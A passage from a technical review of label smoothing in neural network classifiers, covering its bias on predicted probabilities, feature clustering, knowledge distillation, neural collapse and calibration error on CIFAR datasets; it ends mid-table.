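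Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, measure distances from the largest logit instead of the true class's. Their starting point is the same loss in yet another arrangement. Dividing by 1 − α and dropping constants leaves the ordinary loss plus α/(1 − α) times KL(u ‖ p). They then compare this divergence with the average distance from the top logit,

D = (1/K) Σ_k (max_j z_j − z_k)

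The logarithm of the sum of exponentials is never smaller than the largest logit, and never larger than it by more than log K. With the constants written out, this gives

KL(u ‖ p) ≤ D ≤ KL(u ‖ p) + log K

Smoothing is therefore approximately a linear penalty on the distances between logits. For ten classes the two quantities can differ by up to 2.30, but the difference is almost constant for confident predictions. It is 2.29 at 99% confidence and approaches 2.30 as confidence rises. A constant has no effect on the gradient, so the linear approximation is very good where overconfidence is a problem.

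Liu and colleagues object that such a penalty always pulls towards equal logits, which would give every class a score of 1/K and make the classifier useless. They instead penalize only distances above a chosen margin. They acknowledge that the ordinary loss stops the pull long before the scores become equal, but smoothing still pulls the logits together on images whose confidence is already appropriate.

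### The confidence penalty reverses the divergence

A more direct way to discourage high confidence is to reward entropy in the scores. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* mentioned this option, noted that it was not equivalent to smoothing, and left it untested. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, tried it with the loss

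−log p_y − β H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the scores and β sets the strength. Since −H(p) equals KL(p ‖ u) minus a constant, the only structural difference from smoothing is the order of the two distributions inside the divergence.

The order of u and p has a large effect when scores are extreme. KL(u ‖ p) weights every class equally, so a single class with a score near zero can make it very large. KL(p ‖ u) weights each class by its score, so classes with scores near zero contribute almost nothing, and the total can't exceed log K.

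The confidence penalty still has a finite optimum. If the wrong logits are equal, the loss is lowest where the true-class score times the gap between the true and wrong logits equals 1/β. With ten classes, the best score is 99.96% for β = 0.1, compared with 91% for label smoothing with α = 0.1. Raising β to about 0.24 moves the confidence penalty's optimum to 91% as well, and the two methods then differ only in how strongly their gradients push the score toward it. At 99% confidence, the gradient on the true logit is +0.080 with smoothing and +0.006 with the confidence penalty. At 99.99%, the gradients are +0.090 and +0.0002, so the confidence penalty barely corrects a network that has far overshot the optimum.

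The confidence penalty's weak pull on small scores may also be an advantage. Pereyra and colleagues point out that when a network is shown a BMW, it is better for it to give "Audi" a score of one in a thousand and "carrot" one in a billion than the reverse, because the scores of wrong classes show how the network generalizes. Smoothing pushes the carrot logit up by the full α/K at every step, while the confidence penalty pushes it roughly in proportion to its tiny score.

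On CIFAR-10, Pereyra and colleagues trained a 40-layer DenseNet without data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Its test error was 7.04% with dropout (switching off random units during training) alone, 6.89% with smoothing added, and 6.77% with the confidence penalty added instead. The strengths that worked best on held-out images were α = 0.1 for smoothing and β = 0.1 for the penalty. The improvements amount to 15 and 27 images out of 10,000, and without repeated runs it is unclear how much of them is chance. With data augmentation, the confidence penalty gave no improvement. The two settings produced nearly the same accuracy even though their optimal scores are very different, 91% for smoothing and 99.96% for the penalty.

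### Ambiguous images and the built-in bias

The optimum so far assumes that each training image has one certain label. Suppose instead that 70% of a large set of blurry photographs show cats, and the network can't distinguish between the photographs. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target for "cat" is 0.91 on 70% of them and 0.01 on the other 30%, which averages to 0.637 + 0.003 = 0.64. The expected loss depends only on the average target, so it is lowest when the network gives "cat" a score of 0.64, although the true probability is 0.70.

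In general, if η is the true probability of a class given the image, the best score with unlimited data is

s = (1 − α) η + α/K

| True probability η | Best score, K = 10 | Best score, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.910 | 0.901 |
| 0.90 | 0.820 | 0.811 |
| 0.70 | 0.640 | 0.631 |
| 0.50 | 0.460 | 0.451 |

The map keeps the classes in the same order, so the best prediction doesn't change. But it lowers every probability above 1/K by α(η − 1/K), so the reduction is greatest for the clearest images. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, also conclude from this formula that smoothing encourages a model to be less confident on all samples. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) makes a related criticism, finding that using one α everywhere causes high bias where even the best possible classifier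 would rarely be wrong.

Smoothing would therefore harm the calibration of an ideal network. A network that learned the true probabilities from one-hot labels would have an ECE of zero, but one that learned the smoothed probabilities perfectly would be underconfident everywhere, with an ECE of α × (accuracy − 1/K). With α = 0.1, that is 8.5 percentage points at 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 points at 75% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

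Smoothing can improve calibration only because one-hot training tends to leave real networks overconfident on new images. Smoothing biases them towards underconfidence, which can offset that error. The two may not cancel exactly, because the formula doesn't adjust α for how badly a particular network has overfitted.

If this account is right, the best α should depend on how much overconfidence it has to offset. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, found such a pattern with a ResNet-32. Of five strengths from 0.01 to 0.09, 0.05 gave the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 gave the lowest on the harder CIFAR-100. As they added CIFAR-10 training images, the network became more accurate and the best α kept falling. They conclude that smoothing works by bringing average confidence into line with accuracy over the whole dataset, without calibrating individual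 predictions more finely. They picked the strengths in the first comparison on the test data, which biases the resulting ECE downward but matters less for the trend.

### Undoing the bias

Solving the formula for η gives the inverse map:

η = (s − α/K) / (1 − α)

With ten classes and α = 0.1, a score of 0.64 maps back to 0.70, and 0.91 maps back to 1. This is valid only for scores between 0.01 and 0.91, and a trained network's scores don't stay in that range. Any score above 0.91 becomes a "probability" above 1, and any score below 0.01 becomes negative.

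Yamasaki and Tanaka checked how often corrected scores fall outside the range from 0 to 1, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.2. At least one of the ten scores did so for about 81% of test images and 90% of training images, but the average excess was small. The rates are high because the ideal score for a wrong class on a clear image is α/K, which the inverse map sends to exactly zero, so a score even slightly below α/K becomes negative.

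Their alternative applies the smoothing formula to both the network's scores and the label, and computes the cross-entropy between the two smoothed distributions. The softmax scores then estimate η directly, with no correction afterwards, and the optimal logit gap on a clear image is infinite again. Over 20 runs at α = 0.2, this version averaged 6.97% test error, compared with 7.81% for ordinary smoothing and 7.84% for one-hot labels. For each run they used the epoch with the lowest test error, so all three figures somewhat understate the error. Even so, the result suggests that a finite logit gap isn't what improves accuracy.

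Removing the bias may worsen calibration. The inverse map is valid only if the network has learned the smoothed probabilities correctly. If a network's confidence is about right only because smoothing has offset its overfitting, the map raises the confidence of nearly every prediction and makes the network overconfident again.

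## How smoothing narrows the spread of predicted scores

Smoothing lowers a trained network's maximum confidence, because the loss on a clear image is lowest at a score such as 91%. It also narrows the spread of scores below that maximum, so images of the same class get more similar scores.

A lower ceiling on the logit gaps and a narrower spread between them both make logits smaller, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose three training photographs of cats have gaps of 6, 10 and 14 between the cat logit and the others. Halving every logit would give gaps of 3, 5 and 7. Confidence would fall, but doubling the logits would restore it exactly. If training instead pulled the gaps to 4.3, 4.5 and 4.7, confidence would also fall, but no single multiplier could restore the original gaps. A narrower spread is therefore harder to undo after training than a lower ceiling, which matters for temperature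 scaling and for abstaining on doubtful images.

### Clusters in the last layer

Müller and colleagues looked for these effects in the activations that feed the last layer, the list of numbers x that a network computes for an image just before the logits. The last layer holds a list of weights w_k for each class, which they call the class's template. Apart from a constant, the logit for class k is the product x·w_k, and it is related to the distance between the image and the template:

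‖x − w_k‖² = x·x − 2 x·w_k + w_k·w_k

The first term is the same for every class and the last term is usually about the same, so a higher logit means a shorter distance. A smoothed label gives all the wrong classes the same target, so training pulls an image towards its own class's template and to equal distances from the others.

To visualize this, Müller and colleagues chose three classes, found the plane that passes through the three classes' templates, and projected 100 images of each class onto it. They used the CIFAR-10 classes airplane, automobile and bird for AlexNet, an early convolutional network. For ResNet-56, they used beaver, dolphin and otter from CIFAR-100, which all belong to the aquatic mammals superclass.

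With one-hot labels, the training images formed broad clusters. With smoothing (α = 0.1), the clusters sat at the corners of a regular triangle and were much tighter, which reflects the narrower spread of scores. The CIFAR-100 projections also covered a much smaller range of values under smoothing, which reflects the lower ceiling. Accuracy hardly changed with smoothing, going from 86.8% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100.

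In the smoothed CIFAR-100 network, one cluster was very tight for training images but spread towards the centre of the triangle for held-out images. The centre is equally far from all three templates, so an image there has about the same logit for each of the three classes. The training loss acts only on training images, so a new photograph of an otter that looks partly like a beaver can land anywhere between the otter and beaver clusters.

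With the lower ceiling, such differences show up in the confidence. Suppose an image lies on the line from its class's cluster to the common centre of all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and its logit gap shrinks in proportion to its distance from the cluster. The table compares a smoothed network, which has a logit gap of 4.5 at its clusters, with a network that has a gap of 20.

| Position of the image | Confidence, gap of 4.5 | Confidence, gap of 20 |
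|---|---|---|
| In the cluster | 91% | above 99.99% |
| A quarter of the way to the centre | 77% | above 99.99% |
| Halfway | 51% | 99.96% |
| Three quarters of the way | 26% | 94% |

An image halfway to the centre still gets almost full confidence with the larger gap, but the same relative shift lowers confidence by 40 percentage points with the smaller one. A smoothed network can therefore give new images a wide range of confidences even though it gives its training images nearly identical confidences.

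On CIFAR-100, label smoothing reduced only the confusions between classes in different superclasses. Müller and colleagues tested this for a reviewer and reported the results in *Authors' response for paper "When Does Label Smoothing Help?"*. Over five runs, one-hot networks made 2,786 errors on average, of which 1,209 confused two classes in the same superclass. Smoothed networks made 2,732 errors, of which 1,217 were within a superclass. The difference is small, and Müller and colleagues asked for more experiments before anyone relies on it, but the results don't suggest that the equal spacing in training, seen in the regular triangles, makes similar classes easier to tell apart.

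### Images learned early and late

Wang and colleagues tested whether the logits of a trained network still reflect differences in difficulty between training images. They measured difficulty by an image's "learned epoch", the first epoch from which the network classifies it correctly at every epoch until training ends. If a network classifies a photograph correctly at epoch 8, incorrectly at epoch 30 and correctly from epoch 31 onwards, the learned epoch is 31. Networks tend to fit easy images first, so a late learned epoch suggests a hard image. The measure is somewhat noisy because a single late mistake makes an easy image count as hard.

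Wang and colleagues plotted histograms of the largest logit for every CIFAR training image, grouped by the epoch in which the network learned the image. With one-hot labels, the logits of a ResNet-32 covered a wide range, and the groups remained partly distinct. With smoothing, the logits fell in a narrower range, and images learned early were no longer distinguishable from those learned late. Penalizing the absolute size of the logits had much the same effect, so label smoothing isn't the only cause of this narrowing.

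Label smoothing seems to narrow the histogram of largest logits more than shrinking every logit by the same factor would, especially on CIFAR-10. There, the horizontal axis reaches 34 for the one-hot network and 10 for the smoothed network (α = 0.05). Shrinking every logit by that ratio would make the histogram's peak about 3.4 times as tall, but judging by the vertical axes, the smoothed peak is more than ten times as tall. On CIFAR-100, with α = 0.09, the range halves and the peak is about three and a half times as tall. These readings are rough because a few extreme images can set the range. The largest logit is also an imperfect measure of confidence, which depends only on the differences between logits.

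Wang and colleagues conclude that smoothing loses information about which images are hard. Their histograms cover only training images, where the clusters are tightest, so smoothing probably loses less of this information on new images.

### How much information the logits keep

Müller and colleagues estimated the loss of information more directly, using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They took 600 CIFAR-10 training photographs, 300 of airplanes and 300 of dogs, and estimated the mutual information between the identity of the input photograph and the difference between a ResNet-56's "airplane" and "dog" logits. Random crops and flips made this difference vary a little for each photograph, and they treated this variation as noise.

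If every photograph had a clearly distinct logit difference, the mutual information would be log 600, or about 6.4. If the logit difference revealed only whether the photograph showed an airplane or a dog, it would be log 2, or about 0.69. During training, the estimated mutual information rose quickly and then fell slowly. It fell more with smoothing, and late in training it stayed only slightly above log 2, so the logit difference then contained little information beyond the label.

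Multiplying all logits by the same number would also multiply the noise and leave the estimate unchanged, so the fall in the estimate reflects a narrower spread, not the lower ceiling. The estimate is otherwise crude because it covers one pair of classes, averages five altered copies of each photograph, and assumes that the noise has a bell-shaped distribution of the same width for every photograph.

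Knowledge distillation, which trains a small network (the student) on the scores of a larger one (the teacher), can test whether smoothing removes differences between photographs from the scores. A teacher that gives a photograph 90% for "cat", 8% for "dog" and almost nothing for "truck" provides more information than the label "cat". If smoothing removes such differences, teachers trained with smoothing should be less useful.

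On CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues distilled a ResNet-56 teacher into an AlexNet student trained only on the teacher's scores. When the teacher had been trained on one-hot labels, they softened its scores with temperatures from 1 to 16, but when it had been trained with label smoothing, with α up to 0.75, they kept the temperature at 1. They also trained students directly on smoothed labels, without a teacher.

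To compare the three groups fairly, the researchers calculated the average probability each set of targets gave to wrong classes and expressed it as an equivalent α. Students of one-hot teachers always did better than students trained directly on smoothed labels. Students of smoothed teachers did no better than the directly trained ones, and sometimes worse, even though smoothing made the teachers more accurate up to α = 0.6. Because the comparison matches the average softness of the targets, a lower ceiling on confidence can't explain the result. The one-hot teachers' advantage must come from how their scores vary between images and between wrong classes.

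A smaller experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, showed the same pattern. A teacher trained with dropout had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%.

### Whether smoothed teachers harm their students

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, disputed the practical conclusion. They accepted that smoothing erases information within a class, and they distinguished its lowering of the average score from its reduction of the variance. But they argued that the lost information, such as how much a particular poodle resembles a fish, matters little because the network can already tell the two classes apart. For similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, they found that smoothing moved the cluster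 centres further apart, which should help a student network.

Shen and colleagues found that training a ResNet-50 teacher with label smoothing on ImageNet raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 student from 71.4% to 71.8% and that of a ResNet-50 student from 76.3% to 77.1%. Gains were larger on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, where the ResNet-18 student rose from 77.1% to 78.4%. The smoothed CUB teacher was also 1.6 points more accurate, so the student's gain doesn't show that the teacher's softer scores were more informative. Shen and colleagues regard the teacher's accuracy as the main influence on the student.

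They also measured erasure by the variance of the teacher's scores within each class. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, smoothing reduced this variance from 0.3217 to 0.3106, or about 3%. This measure can't separate erasure from the narrowing of scores. Exactly learning the smoothed probabilities at α = 0.1 would multiply every difference between scores by 0.9, which alone would cut the variance by 19%.

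The disagreement may depend on the distillation temperature. Shen and colleagues used a temperature of 1 throughout. In *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022), Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues varied the temperature on ImageNet with ResNet-50 teachers, using α = 0.1 for the teachers trained with label smoothing.

| Student | Temperature | Accuracy, one-hot teacher | Accuracy, smoothed teacher |
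|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 69.6% | 66.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 76.5% | 77.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 75.4% | 75.8% |

They argue that a smoothed teacher still gives a standard poodle a noticeable score for "miniature poodle", and that a higher temperature brings this score closer to the score for the correct class. The student then learns features that lie closer to the similar class, which cancels the benefit of the wider separation. They therefore recommend using smoothed teachers only at a temperature of 1. The evidence is strong for the small student, which lost three points at temperatures of 2 and 3 compared with a one-hot teacher, but weak for the ResNet-50 student, which did slightly better with the smoothed teacher even at a temperature of 3.

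Chandrasegaran and colleagues argue that this resolves the dispute, and that the harm occurs only at higher temperatures. That fits the MNIST result, where matching the student's logits to the teacher's was equivalent to using a high temperature. It doesn't fit the CIFAR-10 result, because Müller and colleagues used their smoothed teachers at a temperature of 1. The results more likely differ because the one-hot teachers used for comparison ran at different temperatures. Müller and colleagues let them use higher temperatures, which bring out small differences between wrong classes, while Shen and colleagues held them at 1, where their scores are closer to plain labels. The datasets may also matter, since Müller and colleagues, in their reply to reviewers, link erasure to near-perfect training accuracy, which is easier to reach on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

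Whether a smoothed teacher harms its student therefore depends on the setting, but both replies accept that smoothing removes information. Two papers from 2025 suggest that this information is useful. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* compared distillation with plain smoothing on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two gave similar improvements on the full training sets, but when students had only part of the data, only distillation made better use of the limited images. In *Label Smoothing++*, the most effective teachers on CIFAR-100 were networks that learned how to divide the smoothed probability among the wrong classes instead of spreading it evenly.

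### Neural collapse

Tight, equally spaced clusters also appear without smoothing if training goes on long enough. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this neural collapse in 2020. As training continues after the network has fitted its training set, the features of each class converge to a single point, and the class centres become equally spaced around their common mean. With three classes, the centres form an equilateral triangle. The last layer's template for each class lines up with that class's centre.

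Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, measured how smoothing affects this process. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for 800 epochs, without data augmentation and with α = 0.05. They measured collapse within classes by dividing the variation inside each class by the variation between class centres. Multiplying all features by a constant doesn't change this ratio, so it captures the spread separately from the ceiling. Smoothed networks reached lower values sooner. Their class centres were also closer to equally spaced, even when compared with those of unsmoothed networks at the same degree of collapse within classes.

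The average size of the features and weights, which determines how large the logits can be, was much smaller under smoothing and kept falling as α grew. Collapse was weaker at very small and very large values of α and fairly stable between 0.02 and 0.8, so the spread of the scores has no such simple relation to α.

Guo, Ross and colleagues also solved a simplified model in which training can choose each image's features freely, without any earlier layers to produce them. Their solution implies that the best gap between the true logit and each of the others is

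gap = ln(K/(α + c) − K + 1)

where c grows with the strength of weight decay. Without weight decay, c is zero and the formula reduces to the one for a smoothed label alone. Weight decay enters the formula just as extra smoothing would. With ten classes and c = 0.01, the gap is 6.9 for one-hot labels and 4.4 for α = 0.1.

In this model, all training images of a class end up at the same point with either hard or smoothed labels, so the final spread is zero in both cases. Smoothing does lower the maximum score. Real smoothed networks would then have a narrower spread because they get closer to the optimum in the same training time. Guo, Ross and colleagues offer a partial reason for this. Near the optimum, smoothing makes the curvature of the loss more even across directions, which helps gradient descent converge faster.

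Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, support the first part of this account for a different loss, squared error. They prove that when classes are balanced, the features of each class collapse to one point for any choice of class targets, including smoothed ones. This happens because features that are best for one image of a class are best for every image of that class. For squared error, it remains unproven whether the class centres also become equally spaced under smoothing.

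Training in practice may stop well before full collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within ordinary training lengths in a ResNet-50 trained without smoothing on two other image datasets. Guo, Ross and colleagues trained without augmentation, which makes the training set easier to fit, and for 800 epochs, more than twice the 350 in the one-hot CIFAR-10 experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues.

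The best recent measurements on held-out images come from the MaxSup study, in which Zhou and colleagues compared ImageNet ResNet-50s trained with and without smoothing. Smoothing reduced the average distance between features of the same class from 0.311 to 0.263 on training images and from 0.331 to 0.254 on held-out images. It also raised their separation index, which is higher when distances within classes are small compared with distances overall, from 0.403 to 0.469 on training images and from 0.445 to 0.461 on held-out images. Relative to overall distances, smoothing therefore tightened classes much less on held-out images than on training images, as the earlier projections on CIFAR-100 suggested.

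The lost detail still made the features less useful on other datasets. Zhou and colleagues froze the ImageNet networks and trained a new linear classifier on their features for each CIFAR dataset. Compared with one-hot pretraining, smoothed pretraining lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.4% to 71.3% on CIFAR-100.

Collapse can also affect images that the network misclassifies. Guo, Ross and colleagues measured how tightly misclassified CIFAR-10 test images clustered around the centre of the class the network had wrongly chosen. The images moved steadily closer to that centre during training, and after epoch 350 their average loss and the test ECE both rose. A misclassified image near the centre of the wrong cluster gets nearly the same confidence as a correctly classified image there. Label smoothing lowers the maximum confidence, which reduces both scores without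 separating them.

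## How smoothing changes measured calibration on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Six studies from 2019 to 2026 compare the expected calibration error (ECE) of networks trained with and without label smoothing. On CIFAR-100, smoothing lowered ECE in all ten comparisons, and by more than half in eight of them. On CIFAR-10, it lowered ECE in nine comparisons and raised it in two. The CIFAR-10 improvements depend heavily on how researchers define the confidence bins.

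### ECE with and without smoothing

Müller and colleagues made the earliest of these comparisons, with a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100. With one-hot labels, the network's accuracy was below its confidence across the reliability diagram, and its ECE was 15.0 percentage points. With smoothing at α = 0.05, the curve lay close to the diagonal and ECE fell to 2.4 points. On ImageNet, where they did little tuning, α = 0.1 cut the ECE of an Inception-v4 from 7.1 points to 3.5.

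The most recent comparisons come from Horowitz and Gal and from Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*. Both papers propose their own methods and use plain smoothing as a baseline. The table gives accuracy in percent and ECE in percentage points, computed with 15 equal-width bins and no later correction of the scores.

| Dataset | Network | α | ECE, one-hot | ECE, smoothed | Accuracy, one-hot | Accuracy, smoothed | Source |
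|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 0.05 | 15.0 | 2.4 | – | – | Müller and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 17.52 | 7.81 | 76.70 | 76.57 | Mukhoti and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.05 | 19.05 | 11.02 | 77.27 | 76.57 | Mukhoti and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 0.05 | 15.33 | 4.84 | 79.30 | 78.81 | Mukhoti and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 0.05 | 20.98 | 12.89 | 75.48 | 75.95 | Mukhoti and colleagues |
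| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | 0.09 | 19.53 | 2.27 | 64.64 | 63.73 | Wang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 0.05 or 0.1 | 5.90 | 1.39 | 75.29 | 75.18 | Horowitz and Gal |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 0.05 or 0.1 | 8.19 | 3.41 | 76.84 | 77.46 | Horowitz and Gal |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 13.59 | 5.42 | – | – | Bahavan and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-101 | 0.1 | 12.94 | 6.08 | – | – | Bahavan and colleagues |
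| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 4.35 | 2.96 | 95.05 | 94.71 | Mukhoti and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 0.05 | 4.41 | 2.09 | 95.11 | 94.48 | Mukhoti and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 0.05 | 3.23 | 4.26 | 96.14 | 95.80 | Mukhoti and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 0.05 | 4.52 | 1.88 | 95.00 | 94.91 | Mukhoti and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 0.05 | 6.43 | 2.72 | 90.46 | 90.09 | Wang and colleagues |
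| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 5.85 | 2.79 | 93.20 | 94.87 | Liu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101 | 0.05 | 5.74 | 3.56 | 93.33 | 93.23 | Liu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.05 or 0.1 | 2.46 | 3.98 | 93.70 | 94.56 | Horowitz and Gal |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 0.05 or 0.1 | 2.75 | 1.64 | 95.11 | 95.30 | Horowitz and Gal |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 5.85 | 3.59 | – | – | Bahavan and colleagues |
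| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101 | 0.05 | 5.74 | 3.07 | – | – | Bahavan and colleagues |

The accuracy entries are blank for Müller and colleagues, because they measured accuracy at α = 0.1, and for Bahavan and colleagues, because their main results give an average over three datasets.

The rows aren't all independent. Bahavan and colleagues trained the smoothed networks themselves, over three random seeds, but copied the one-hot values from a 2023 paper by Park and colleagues. Bahavan's one-hot values on CIFAR-10 are identical to those of Liu and colleagues, so the two papers share one baseline. Their smoothed values come from separate training runs and differ by 0.8 points for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for ResNet-101, so differences of that size between papers probably mean little.

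Wang and colleagues picked α on the test images, which makes their ECE values for label smoothing somewhat too low, but this bias can't account for the whole reduction. Over five runs on CIFAR-100, ECE averaged 19.53 points (standard deviation 0.36) with one-hot labels and 2.27 points (standard deviation 0.48) with smoothed labels.

The 2026 results confirm the earlier pattern on CIFAR-100, but Horowitz and Gal's one-hot networks were much less overconfident. Their ResNet-50 had an ECE of 5.90 points, about a third of the 17.52 that Mukhoti and colleagues measured. One likely reason is that Horowitz and Gal trained for 200 epochs instead of 350 and kept the network from the epoch with the lowest loss on held-out images, which tends to come before overconfidence is at its worst.

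Smoothing can more easily overcorrect when a model is less overconfident to begin with, which may be why the ResNet-50's ECE on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.46 points to 3.98. The standard deviations over four runs were 0.49 and 0.21, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

The Wide-ResNet of Mukhoti and colleagues, the other CIFAR-10 network whose calibration got worse with smoothing, was the most accurate one in the table. It also had the lowest ECE of their eight networks when all were trained with one-hot labels.

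### Why the right α depends on accuracy

With α = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, training pulls the true class's score towards 0.91. If the network is right on 95% of new images and its scores are near 0.91, those scores are about four percentage points too low. With α = 0.05, the target is 0.955, which is close to the 95% accuracy.

The same α allows much more overconfidence on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Mukhoti and colleagues trained every smoothed network towards a score of 0.95, but the DenseNet-121 classified only 76% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly. If it had given every prediction a score of 0.95, it would have been overconfident by 19 points.

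The measured ECE allows a rough estimate of the smoothed networks' mean confidence. ECE is at least the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy, and it equals that difference when the bins are all overconfident or all underconfident. The smoothed DenseNet-121 had an ECE of 12.89 points and was mostly overconfident, so its mean confidence was probably about 89%. The smoothed Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 was 95.8% accurate with an ECE of 4.26 points. If it was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 91.5%.

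The best correcting temperatures support this reading. They are above 1 for overconfident networks and below 1 for underconfident ones. For the one-hot networks of Mukhoti and colleagues, they ranged from 2.1 to 2.8. For the smoothed networks, they ranged from 1.0 to 1.2 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.8 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10. The same α was therefore too weak for most CIFAR-100 networks and too strong for most CIFAR-10 networks.

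It would be convenient to set α so that the target score equals the expected accuracy. For accuracy A, that gives

α = (1 − A) / (1 − 1/K)

This rule sets the smoothing too high. For the ResNet-32 networks of Wang and colleagues, it gives strengths of 0.11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.37 on CIFAR-100, while the best strengths they found were 0.05 and 0.09. The rule assumes that every new image gets the target score, but many fall between the clusters that training images form and get lower confidence. The mean confidence on new images has to match the accuracy, and we can measure that mean only on held-out data.

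Mean confidence can also end up above the smoothing target. Liu and colleagues trained a vision transformer with smoothing on CIFAR-10 and measured 98.57% accuracy and an ECE of 1.39 points, so its mean confidence must have been at least 97.2%. The target is 95.5% for α = 0.05, the strength they used in their other CIFAR-10 experiments. They don't give a one-hot result for this network, so it's unclear whether smoothing helped.

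Wang and colleagues also ran their sweep over α on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and on 20 Newsgroups, a text collection.

| Dataset | One-hot accuracy | α with the lowest ECE | ECE, one-hot | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.0% | 0.01 | 3.03 | 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 0.05 | 6.43 | 2.72 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 72.9% | 0.09 | 20.82 | 5.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.6% | 0.09 | 19.53 | 2.27 |

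The more accurate networks needed less smoothing. Since 0.09 was the largest value tried, the best α for the last two datasets may be higher. A small change in α could also raise ECE a lot, so an α that works on one dataset may do badly on another.

Datasets differ in much more than accuracy. Wang and colleagues also varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 3,000 to 40,000, which removes some of those differences, and the best α again fell as accuracy rose. But more data also reduces overfitting, so this experiment can't separate the effect of higher accuracy from the effect of a network that is less overconfident for other reasons.

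Liu and colleagues measured the harm from too much smoothing by using a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images.

| α | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (points) | 3.73 | 3.17 | 6.53 | 12.05 | 18.04 |
| Accuracy | 65.02% | 65.78% | 65.02% | 65.39% | 65.60% |

At α = 0.1, ECE was already well above its one-hot value. Further increases of 0.1 in α raised it by 5.5 points and then by 6.0. At this accuracy, a network that learned the smoothed probabilities exactly would lose about 6.5 points of mean confidence for each 0.1 increase in α. The measured increases in ECE are close to that, so nearly all of the smoothing added past the optimum seems to produce underconfidence. Accuracy hardly changed, so tuning α for accuracy alone would not reveal the worse calibration.

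Accuracy isn't a sufficient guide to α. Mukhoti and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, where it was right only about half the time. Smoothing with α = 0.05 replaced the network's overconfidence with a similar amount of underconfidence, although judging by accuracy alone, that α should have been far too weak. The best correcting temperature fell from 1.4 to 0.7, while ECE barely changed, from 15.32 points with one-hot labels to 15.23 with smoothing. How a network trains also matters, and α needs tuning on held-out images for each new combination of network, dataset and training schedule. Each value of α requires another full training run.

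### Errors that remain after smoothing

Even at a well-chosen α, a smoothed network tends to be underconfident in its high-confidence predictions and overconfident in its low-confidence ones.

Wang and colleagues' reliability diagrams for the ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 show that, at α = 0.05, the network was overconfident on images with low confidence scores. Their diagram includes a slight temperature correction (T = 0.94), but they report the same overconfidence without it. Penalizing the size of the logits produced a similar pattern.

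Bahavan and colleagues divided ECE into error from overconfident bins and error from underconfident bins. One-hot networks had almost no underconfident error. Smoothing reduced the overconfident error but substantially raised the underconfident error. On Tiny-ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that smoothing gave better estimates at high confidence than at low confidence, which also suggests that uncertain images are harder to correct.

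The formula for the smoothed probabilities suggests a reason. With ten classes and α = 0.05, smoothing lowers a true probability of 1 by 4.5 points, but a probability of 0.5 by only 2 points. Networks trained on one-hot labels need a smaller correction at the highest confidences and a larger one below them. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50 of Mukhoti and colleagues was about three points overconfident on images to which it gave more than 99%, while confidence and accuracy were 38.7 points apart in its worst bin. Subtracting 4.5 points makes the first group underconfident, and subtracting 2 points barely narrows the gap in the worst bin.

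This argument is rough because smoothing changes the whole course of training. On CIFAR-10, the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin, behaved much as the argument predicts, with one exception.

| Network | CIFAR-10, one-hot | CIFAR-10, smoothed | CIFAR-100, one-hot | CIFAR-100, smoothed |
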